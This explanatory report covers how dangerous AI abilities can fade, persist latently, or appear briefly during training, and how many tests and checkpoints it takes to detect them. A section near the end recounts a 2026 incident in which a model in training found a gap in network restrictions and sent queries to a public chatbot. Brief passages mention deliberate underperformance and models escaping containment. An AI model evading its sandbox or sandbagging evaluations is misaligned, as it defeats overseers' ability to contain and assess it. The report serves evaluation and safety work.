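In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after a single stage of training and corrected the results for guessing. They tested nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into about 100 subjects. For each question, they recorded whether the model's answer went from right to wrong (forgetting) or from wrong to right (backward transfer).

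The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of k options at random. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). The researchers estimate how many questions would go from right to wrong by luck as

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and subtract this from the measured forgetting.

Li and colleagues also compared 13 publicly released fine-tuned models with the models those were trained from, and the same formula can be applied to these results. DeepScaleR-1.5B rose from 35.4% to 36.9% on GPQA, but 15.7% of the questions changed from right to wrong. The formula predicts that luck alone would account for 13.6%, leaving 2.1%. Across all 13 models, between 8% and 22% of GPQA questions changed from right to wrong, or between zero and 6% after subtracting the part predicted from luck.

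Even this correction is probably too small, because it assumes that lucky guesses are as likely as any other correct answers to be right again after training. Suppose a model can answer the same 60% of the questions before and after training, and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is 70% both times. It guesses right before training and wrong afterwards on 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5% of the questions, but the formula subtracts only 3%, so the other 4.5% would look like forgetting even though the model can still answer the same questions.

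Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. Because of the problem with the correction, a low value might mean no forgetting. The table summarises their results.

| Stage of training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code or maths | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest for culture and knowledge | Moderate, highest for maths |
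| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Moderate to high, highest for maths and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

Instruction tuning trains a base model to respond to ordinary requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem before answering. In most of these comparisons, larger models forgot less.

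Harmon and colleagues note that earlier research, including the study by Li and colleagues, reported much more forgetting. Part of the difference comes from the measures. Comparing seven earlier checkpoints with the last one allows seven chances for a lucky guess to make a question look forgotten, while comparing two models allows only one. Random guessing among four options would produce a forgetting score of 65% on the first measure and 19% on the second.

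The losses in culture and general knowledge are harder to dismiss, since they stand out from those in other subjects under the same correction. They would also be expected from gradient descent, because training on maths problems rewards better maths but does not reward keeping facts that those problems never require.

### Measures that worsen as models improve

Some properties of a language model decline during pre-training, even though its predictions keep improving. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied one such property, how well a model's predictions match human reading. People take longer to read words they don't expect. The researchers measured how unexpected each word was to the model using the training loss formula, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. They then calculated how much this number improved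 predictions of people's reading times.

Pythia models matched the reading data best after about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens, as earlier research had found. Smaller models trained for the study peaked at other times. In three of the four sets of reading data, the peak came around the time specialised attention heads suddenly appeared, including induction heads, which copy patterns from the context.

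Disabling the heads one at a time gave mixed results, so the heads themselves don't fully explain the decline. But the match declined less when Aoyama and Wilcox used regularisation to stop the heads from forming during training. They conclude that forming these heads changes what the model learns afterwards.

Aoyama and Wilcox cite research in which larger models predicted names and other rare words better than human readers did. Such a model becomes worse at imitating readers because it has become better at its training task, so it would be misleading to call this a lost ability.

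Safety behaviour can also peak before the end of training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3, an open language model. They gave harmful requests to twelve released checkpoints from several stages of training and had another model judge whether the answers were unsafe. On the AILuminate benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the requests. The rate fell to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning for ordinary conversation, but had risen to 9.8% by the end of reinforcement learning. On another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, it fell from 39.0% to 3.0% and then ended at 3.9%.

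The rise on SORRY-Bench is small enough that it could be chance, since each model answered each request only once. The rise on AILuminate is more convincing. In between, the developers also trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the unsafe rate rose at that stage. A version trained for reasoning gave more unsafe answers than the conversational version at the same stages, but Latif and colleagues caution that the two differed in training data and objectives, so reasoning training may not be the cause.

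Refusing a request is a default behavior and provides little evidence about what a model can do. A tester who simply asked for dangerous information would get far less of it after supervised fine-tuning than before, and could wrongly conclude that training had removed the knowledge. The later rise in unsafe answers wouldn't mean that the model had learned anything new, either.

### Stable methods with changing parts

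By contrast, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports little sign of lost abilities during pre-training. The study tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights on four simple language tasks. One was to complete a sentence such as "When Ana and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the name that hadn't been repeated. Another was to choose a verb form that matched the subject. Once a model had learned a task, its performance mostly stayed level or improved. The only clear decline was in the smallest model's performance on verb forms.

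The researchers also looked for each task's *circuit*, the smallest set of connected components that reproduces most of the model's performance on the task. To check a circuit, they replaced the activity in the rest of the model with its activity on a sentence that has the opposite answer. If the model still gave the original answer, the circuit was enough to produce it. They did this at many checkpoints of models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

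The researchers worked out the model's full method for only the repeated-name task. In the example, some attention heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice. Others use this information to direct attention away from "Tom", and a third group copies "Ana" to the output. Further heads make "Tom" less likely because it has already appeared.

The attention heads that did these jobs changed during training. In a model with 160 million weights, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as from Thursday to Friday, lost that function while another head gained it. Yet the model performed as well as before and used the same method for the repeated-name task. At the checkpoints tested after the circuit formed, the heads that copied names or suppressed repeated ones accounted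 for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer.

A researcher who followed only one of these heads would have concluded that the model was losing the ability. The study of arithmetic in Pythia has a similar weakness, since it counted a heuristic as lost if it moved to another neuron. Measuring internal parts can therefore overstate losses, as can evaluating greedy answers.

Tigges and colleagues' findings are compatible with the evidence of forgotten answers because they measured something different. They averaged each model's performance over 70 to 200 examples of a simple task, so changes on individual examples could cancel out. They also studied pre-training, where the text continually reinforces skills such as tracking names and matching verbs to subjects. Skills that later training data never require don't get this reinforcement.

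They also acknowledge that a more complex task could have many more solutions, and that they tested only one family of models. Their results are good evidence that basic language skills last, but little evidence of whether a model that can partly carry out a difficult computer attack at one checkpoint can still do so at the next.

### Erased or no longer expressed

When a model stops giving correct answers, either it has lost the ability or it still has the ability but the test no longer elicits it. Training has erased the ability only if no fair test can elicit it.

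Some of the apparent forgetting that Harmon and colleagues found was clearly a failure to elicit knowledge the models still had. A model specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. A few examples in the prompt reduced the problem. A Qwen model trained for maths seemed to forget material in many subjects, mainly because it no longer followed the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

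In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of facts that a model could no longer use. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then tested it on new questions, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid. The prompt never contained the fact, so the model had to answer from its weights.

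When the researchers taught each fact by repeating one sentence in two formats, the model ended up answering only 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. To find out whether the difference came from how the model learned a fact or from what it learned afterwards, they taught it one fact and then ten others. It answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact correctly when they taught the later facts by repetition, and 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. How they taught the original fact made no clear difference.

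They then looked at 54 cases, across three training runs, in which the model had learned a fact by repetition but could no longer use it to answer any test question. For each case, they took a sentence stating the fact and compared its log-probability before the model learned the fact, just after, and at the end of training. By the end, the sentences had kept a median of 69% of their original gain in log-probability.

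A model can keep most of the log-probability it gained by learning a fact and still almost never state that fact, because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose learning a fact raises the natural log-probability of its sentence from −30 to −5, and later training lowers it to −12.75. The sentence has kept 69% of its gain and is about 30 million times more probable than before the model learned the fact, but about 2,300 times less probable than just after.

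About 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a fact the model had learned later. This is consistent with newer facts displacing older ones from the model's answers while the older facts remain in the weights.

O'Neill and colleagues describe this evidence as indirect. They measured the probability of one sentence per fact and didn't show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts. The model also got worse at general knowledge and maths questions, so it may have lost some of its general ability to use what it knew. Repetition also changed the weights more than varied examples did, which could explain part of the difference in their effects.

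Lost behaviour did return in other research. In one study, fine-tuned models regained earlier abilities when the prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data. In another, models improved on tasks they seemed to have forgotten when researchers added part of a solution, or even a meaningless string of text, to the prompt. Researchers have also undone edits to a model's facts by switching off fewer than 10% of the edited weights. This reversed more than 70% of the edits they hadn't used to choose those weights.

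These results come from studies of particular facts and tasks, so they don't show that every lost ability survives. A model could retain a fact more easily than a long chain of skills. No number of failures can prove that an ability has gone, but a single well-controlled success can show that it remained.

To find out whether later training has removed a dangerous skill, a developer therefore has to try to bring it back, for example by changing the prompt, adding examples or briefly fine-tuning the model. If the skill returns with very little help, the model's failure to show it on the ordinary test was a poor reason to consider the model safe.

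## How many tests it takes to find a brittle ability

When a model fails every question in a test, the result is reassuring only if a model with a crude version of the ability would probably have got at least one right. That probability depends on the number and variety of questions, how many answers the tester collects for each, and how the tester marks the answers.

### The basic calculation

Let q be an ability's coverage, the share of the possible test questions on which it works. Suppose for now that the model always succeeds on those questions and always fails on the others. One question chosen at random misses the ability with probability 1 − q, and n independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

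1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the coverage is 5%, ten questions give a 40% chance of at least one success, and 59 give a 95% chance. A 95% chance takes 299 questions if the coverage is 1%, and nearly 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

The formula also shows what a tester can conclude from a test with no successes. If the coverage were above about 3/n, n questions would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) So after 300 failures in a row, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the coverage is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

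The probability that the model lacks the skill also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not the same as this confidence. Suppose a tester starts out 90% sure that a model has a skill with a coverage of 1%, and thinks that otherwise it lacks the skill entirely. After 299 failures, the tester should still give the model a 31% chance of having the skill, compared with about 5% for a tester who started at 50%.

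The risk of missing at least one skill also grows with the number of skills. If a model has 20 separate dangerous skills, each with a coverage of 1%, and the tester asks 299 questions about each, the chance of missing at least one is 64%. The tester needs about 600 questions per skill for a 95% chance of finding all 20.

Coverage depends on the choice of questions, so the tester partly controls q. The no-carry addition model gets 30% of two-digit sums right, 5% of five-digit sums and 0.25% of ten-digit sums. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester would need 9, 59 or about 1,200 questions respectively. Testers can find a crude ability much faster with easy questions than with hard ones, but they may prefer hard, realistic tasks when testing for a dangerous skill, because those are closer to the harm. If every sum in the test involves a carry, q is zero and no number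 of questions will reveal the ability.

The calculation also assumes that the model can't succeed by luck. On questions with four options, a model that always guesses scores 25% on average, and a model that knows 1% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 25.75%. Telling the two apart takes about 36,000 questions if the tester wants a 95% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the answers were practically impossible to guess, 299 questions would be enough.

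### More questions or more answers

A model may also be unreliable on the questions its ability covers. If its pass rate on those questions is r and the tester collects k answers to each, a covered question produces at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. The chance that the whole test finds the ability is then

1 − (1 − q(1 − (1 − r)ᵏ))ⁿ

The table shows how many tests it takes to have a 95% chance of finding the ability when q is 1% and r is 20%. The last column gives the total cost if writing a question costs as much as generating and marking ten answers.

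| Answers per question | Questions | Total answers | Cost, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,497 | 1,497 | 16,467 |
| 3 | 613 | 1,839 | 7,969 |
| 7 | 378 | 2,646 | 6,426 |
| 10 | 335 | 3,350 | 6,700 |
| 20 | 302 | 6,040 | 9,060 |

Asking the same question again never reduces the total number of answers needed. A second answer helps only if the ability covers the question and the first answer happened to fail, whereas a new question might be one that the ability covers. If a computer can generate questions at almost no cost, a tester should ask each one once. If experts have to write them, it is worth collecting several answers to each, up to about seven in this example, to reduce the number of questions needed. Even with unlimited answers per question, the tester would still need at least 299 questions, the same number as for a perfectly reliable ability.

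The best number of repeats also depends on how the model is unreliable. Repeats are wasted on the no-carry model, but if a model has the same low pass rate on every question, another answer to an old question is just as useful as an answer to a new one.

Repeating a test helps only if the model's answers can vary. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a correct one-token answer with a probability of 0.2 never appears if a wrong one has a probability of 0.8. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against reducing the randomness of a model's answers to make scores steadier, because this can distort the average score. It can also eliminate the rare successes a tester is looking for.

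Miller mainly studies how precisely a test measures an average score, where the trade-off is similar. If the questions' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average by a third. Sampling more answers can reduce it by at most two thirds in total, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

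Some methods use early results to set how many more answers to collect for each question. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need a theory of capability, suggests starting with a few answers to each question, measuring how much the results vary, and dividing the remaining answers in proportion to that variation. This makes the average score more precise, but it can miss a rare ability. A model that passes a question 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row. The results for that question would then show no variation, so it would get no more answers.

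Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough. As a safeguard, it is more cautious when performance is close to zero. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten rounds, it removed 57% to 97% of the 2,000 planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. On a coding benchmark, their confidence intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling with the same 1,100 outputs. Narrower intervals around an average help compare models, but they don't guarantee that the test includes any of the few questions a crude ability can answer.

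### Similar questions count for less

The formulas above treat every question as a separate chance to find the ability. But a heuristic usually succeeds or fails on whole groups of similar inputs. If the no-carry model can add 23 + 45, it can also add 24 + 45, and if it fails on 27 + 45, it will fail on 28 + 45 too.

Suppose a tester writes 30 questions and makes ten variants of each, for a test of 300 questions. If a heuristic works on either all ten variants of a question or none, the test has only 30 independent chances to find it. With a coverage of 1%, the chance of finding it is 26%, compared with 95% for 300 independent questions. If the model fails all 300 questions, the tester can claim only that the coverage is below about 10%.

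Miller measured how much this matters in published benchmarks, using results for Anthropic's models. He calculated the *standard error*, or how much a score would typically vary with a different selection of questions, first treating all questions as independent, then accounting for the groups they came in. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision. This follows from the ratio of the two standard errors, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

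| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error, grouped ÷ independent | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

In DROP, the 16 or so questions about each passage together provide less information than two independent questions would. In RACE-H, questions about the same passage overlap much less, so the number of questions per passage isn't enough to predict how much information is lost to overlap.

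Someone looking for an unknown heuristic doesn't know which inputs it handles the same way, whereas benchmark designers know which questions share a passage. A tester might vary the names and numbers in a problem when the heuristic depends on the order of the clauses. Rewording has turned some models' failures into successes, so variants of a question are useful, but for a fixed number of tests, questions that differ in many respects are more useful.

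### Credit for part of a task

How a tester marks answers can make a partial ability easier or harder to find. If one mistake ruins the result of a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The table gives the completion rate for other per-step success rates, and the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of completing the task at least once.

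| Success per step | Whole task completed | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 3,066 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 105 |
| 80% | 11% | 27 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 4 |
| 99% | 90% | 2 |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 80% would at first seem to make almost no progress on a test that accepts only complete solutions, and then to improve rapidly. A tester who grades each step would see the improvement from the beginning, often from a few attempts.

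Marking each digit reveals the no-carry model's partial rule almost at once, but the score doesn't show whether the model will ever learn to carry. Partial credit therefore gives earlier warnings, but some of them will be about abilities that never become reliable.

### The dispute over sudden emergence

Researchers first argued about this effect when comparing models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not predict such abilities. This was worrying for safety, because a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

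In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of score produced most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability of about p^L, as in the ten-step task. They acknowledged that tokens aren't independent but found that GPT-3 models of different sizes followed the predicted pattern on arithmetic. Performance on four-digit addition jumped at a certain model size when they marked whole answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers.

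Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the models on many more sums. Every model then scored above chance, even when only completely correct answers counted, including the smaller models that had seemed unable to do the task. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will usually get no answers right on a test with 100 questions. In a collection of benchmarks called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the right option as the most probable.

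Critics replied that a smoother score may measure something other than the ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. If a question has four options and each is equally likely to be correct, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second model scores much better, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, still jumps under continuous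 scores.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the all-or-nothing score but measured it much more finely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to a limit of about 100,000, and divides the number of correct answers by the number sampled. This let them detect success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. The method needs an automatic check for correct answers, and it doesn't work on questions that a model can get right by guessing.

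They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion weights and found that on several tasks the success rate P followed

P = e^(−c/N^α)

where N is the number of weights and c and α are constants for the task. Using only the models with up to 1.5 billion weights, they predicted that the largest one would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems, and it solved 5.990%. This was their best result. For another series of models, the prediction on the same problems was about 3% too high, and on a task about guessing films from emojis it was 19% too high.

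The formula also failed on eight unusual in-context learning tasks. On five, performance improved faster and faster as the models grew, which made it hard to predict. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a second, better mechanism might take over in larger models, but their only evidence is that a formula with two mechanisms fits the curves better.

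More recent work supports neither side completely. Zhao, Qin and colleagues attribute some sudden jumps to a gradual rise in the share of training runs that learn an ability. They replaced whole-answer marking with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and found that runs still split into successes and failures. A jump between single models of different sizes can therefore be real even if models of the smaller size can also learn the ability.

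In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed such jumps during training. They tested Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, ten training runs for each size, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. In the runs they examined, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, but its timing varied between runs, and some smaller models never made it.

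The researchers also found that, in each case, the model had learned to direct its attention to the relevant earlier tokens. When they copied these attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, that checkpoint showed most of the improvement. It therefore already had much of what the task required, but neither whole-answer marking nor the probability of the correct token would have given a tester much warning of the jump.

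Each of these tasks was a single prompt with a one-token answer, so there were no intermediate steps to score separately. The checkpoints were also mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so the change could have been gradual between them. The results are strong evidence that some jumps remain even with continuous scores, but weaker evidence about long tasks, which require many smaller skills that a model might learn at different times.

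*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims a jump, including a continuous score, questions sorted by difficulty, varied prompts and a search for internal changes that precede the jump. Finer scoring is worth the effort because it often detects a crude ability sooner, but a lack of visible progress is weak evidence that none will follow.

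### Forecasting rare successes

Some successes are too rare to find with a test of practical size but would still occur when millions of people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict them from small samples. For each request, they estimated the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer shows a given behaviour. Requests with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 will both usually look like failures in a small sample, but the first is a thousand times more likely to succeed.

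They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. If Q(n) is the level that one request in n exceeds, their method assumes that for large n

−ln Q(n) = A/n^b

where A and b are constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 0.03%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1.8%. The values of −ln Q are then 8 and 4. If each tenfold increase in requests halves this value, one request in 10,000 should have a probability above 14%, and one in 100,000 above 37%. A test of 1,000 requests could thus give warning of a request that works more than a third of the time, even if no such request was in the test.

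Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models with requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts for the single most successful request were less accurate. Across their tests, 72% of these were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The average error was a factor of about 50, although the probabilities involved were mostly tiny.

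In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer or keyword, which takes less compute than sampling but counts only one way of succeeding. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each request and looked for keywords. Of the forecasts about when the most successful request would work more than half the time, 75% were correct.

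The method has two limits when used to find brittle abilities. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and always to more requests of the same kind. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of another rare behaviour in 12 models, and the results varied substantially with the choice of prompts. A forecast from one kind of prompt may therefore be badly wrong for another.

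The method also requires the chance of success to rise gradually from hopeless requests to promising ones. It doesn't for the no-carry model, so a thousand failures on sums with a carry are no evidence that the model can do sums without one. Forecasting works best for abilities that are unreliable on many inputs, and may miss one that is reliable on a few.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful answer to a given query. It samples from an altered model that produces such answers more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

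### Searching for unforeseen abilities

All these calculations start with an ability the tester has thought of. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a language model invent the tests instead. One model, the "scientist", receives a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new type of task and writes a program to run it. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to existing tasks. Otherwise, a second model, the "subject", attempts the task several times, and a program or another model marks the answers. The result is added to the collection, and the process repeats.

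With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about $0.10 each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT-4o unexpectedly failed at some, such as carrying out three arithmetic operations in sequence, and unexpectedly succeeded at others, such as solving a logic puzzle with 17 clues.

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marking agreed well with the reviewers' marking, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of answers marked as successes that are real successes with the share of real successes that are marked as such. Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, and the automatic marking was slightly too generous.

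Lenient marking is a problem when a single success counts as a discovery. If a marker wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, a test with 300 questions produces about three false successes even if the model lacks the ability. Someone therefore has to check the successes by hand, which takes little time when they are rare.

These figures measure the quality of the tasks the search found, not how many abilities it missed. About 20% of proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, compared with 27% over the whole run, so the search was far from exhausted. Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is stable, but it also means that repeating the search may not find the abilities the first run missed, although using a different scientist model might.

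### What a comprehensive evaluation covers

Testers need a usable definition of "sufficiently broad testing". An evaluation is *comprehensive* for an ability, down to a coverage q and a pass rate r, if a model that reached those levels at any point in training would have at least a 95% chance of producing a success that the tester recognises. A tester can't judge whether a test is large enough without values for q and r.

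To meet this standard, the questions must cover every kind of input on which a crude version of the ability might work, including easy cases as well as realistic ones. The tester then applies the formulas to each kind separately, counting groups of similar questions instead of individual questions. The tester must also ask in several ways, because q can be effectively zero for plain prompts, as it was at some checkpoints of the image generator that learned to draw small blue circles.

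The scoring must give partial credit on long tasks and make lucky guesses unlikely. The tester must also test enough checkpoints this way to catch an ability that fades, and the number needed depends on how quickly abilities appear and disappear. Even then, the definition covers only the inputs and ways of asking that someone thought to include, and it assumes that the model doesn't deliberately underperform.

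The number of answers needed grows quickly because these requirements multiply. For a coverage of 1% and a pass rate of 20%, one answer to each of 1,497 questions, asked in five ways at 20 checkpoints, comes to about 150,000 answers for a single kind of input. This is practical for short questions that a program can mark. If each answer is an hour-long attempt to break into a computer system, the total is 17 years of running time. A developer could spread this over many machines but would be unlikely to do so for every skill. For such tasks, testers will usually have to accept a higher q or r, or test the individual steps and judge from those whether the model could complete the whole task.

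## How often to test during training

Even a large and varied test covers only the checkpoint it is run on. If an ability forms after one test and fades before the next, neither test detects it.

### Why an ability that fades can still matter

An ability that is gone by the end of training can still do harm if someone uses the model before then. Developers of open models such as Pythia and OLMo 3 publish intermediate checkpoints, which anyone can download. Companies also use their closed models before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stage between research and release in which the company's employees use models for practical work. Someone could also steal a checkpoint. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that developers accept that some systems may be unsafe even to create, because a thief could misuse them or they could escape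 containment.

In reinforcement learning, a model may also run code or search for information while it trains. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026, in which a model in training had to find information about the writer of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the model found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI manually stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert. It then paused all other training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

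OpenAI stopped training this model, even though the reward already penalised what it had done. Further training might have made the behaviour rare, and a test of the finished model could then have found nothing, although a partly trained version had already reached the internet. Nobody can know whether the behaviour would have faded, because OpenAI ended the run. But the incident shows that a model can cause a security problem before anyone tests the final version.

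### The chance of testing at the right time

Developers can space their tests by training compute, the amount of calculation that training has used. Suppose a developer tests each time compute grows by a factor g, and an ability lasts while compute grows by a factor R. If g = 4 and R = 2, the tests might fall at 1, 4 and 16 units of compute. An ability that appears at 3 units lasts until 6, so the test at 4 can find it, but an ability that appears at 1.5 units is gone by 3, so every test misses it.

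On a logarithmic scale, the tests are ln g apart and the ability lasts for a stretch of length ln R. If it is equally likely to begin anywhere between two tests on this scale, the probability that it is present at a test is

ln R / ln g

The ability is certain to be present during at least one test if R is at least g. For g = 4 and R = 2, the probability is one half. The overall chance of detecting the ability is this probability multiplied by the chance that a test finds the ability when it is present. If that chance is 80%, the overall chance is 40%.

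| Compute grows between tests by | Present at a test, R = 1.1 | R = 1.5 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 times | 14% | 58% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 times | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More frequent tests can also give the developer several chances to find the same ability. If compute grows by 41% between tests, an ability with R = 2 is present at two of them. If each test has an independent 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one does is 96%.

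The few known values of R vary widely. In one Pythia model, an attention head copied names between about 4 billion and 30 billion tokens into training. For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so R was about 7.5, and tests at fourfold intervals would have caught the behaviour. However, this head was only one component, not a whole ability. In the experiments on temporal forgetting, models solved and later failed some maths problems within a single short fine-tuning run.

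Spacing tests by total compute works poorly when later training stages use much less compute than pre-training. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning adds 10. An ability that lasts for all of reinforcement learning spans only a 1.1-fold increase in compute (R = 1.1), and a rule to test at every fourfold increase would require no tests during that stage. Spacing tests by training steps or days makes more sense for later stages. The same reasoning applies on a linear scale, so if tests are 90 days apart, an ability that lasts 30 days has a one in three chance of being present during a test.

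The formula also assumes that abilities appear at random times, but they may appear when the developer changes the training data or the reward. If they form in the middle of each stage and fade by its end, a developer who tests only between stages will miss them every time. Choosing the time of the first test at random, on the scale used to space the tests, would make the formula hold whenever the abilities appear.

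### What developers have promised

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. In that version, Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training", and every three months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms, so using three times the compute with algorithms that are three times as efficient increases it ninefold. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* reports that the company did test models partway through training if they reached the fourfold threshold.

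In October 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) says it had completed its latest tests three days late, and that the delay had improved elicitation. Some of the tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a full assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The company counted these improvements in calendar time because it could not measure their effect precisely. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticises the looser wording, under which Anthropic would only "routinely" check whether a full assessment was due.

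Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 2026, sets no interval for tests during training. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months on the models it has released and some it uses internally. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public. Anthropic may still test as often as before, but it has not promised to, and an ability that comes and goes within a training run need not appear in any of these reports.

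GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues, about the 2026 rewrite as a whole, that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks and notes that such frameworks have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If one company drops a testing schedule, that could therefore affect what regulators expect of others.

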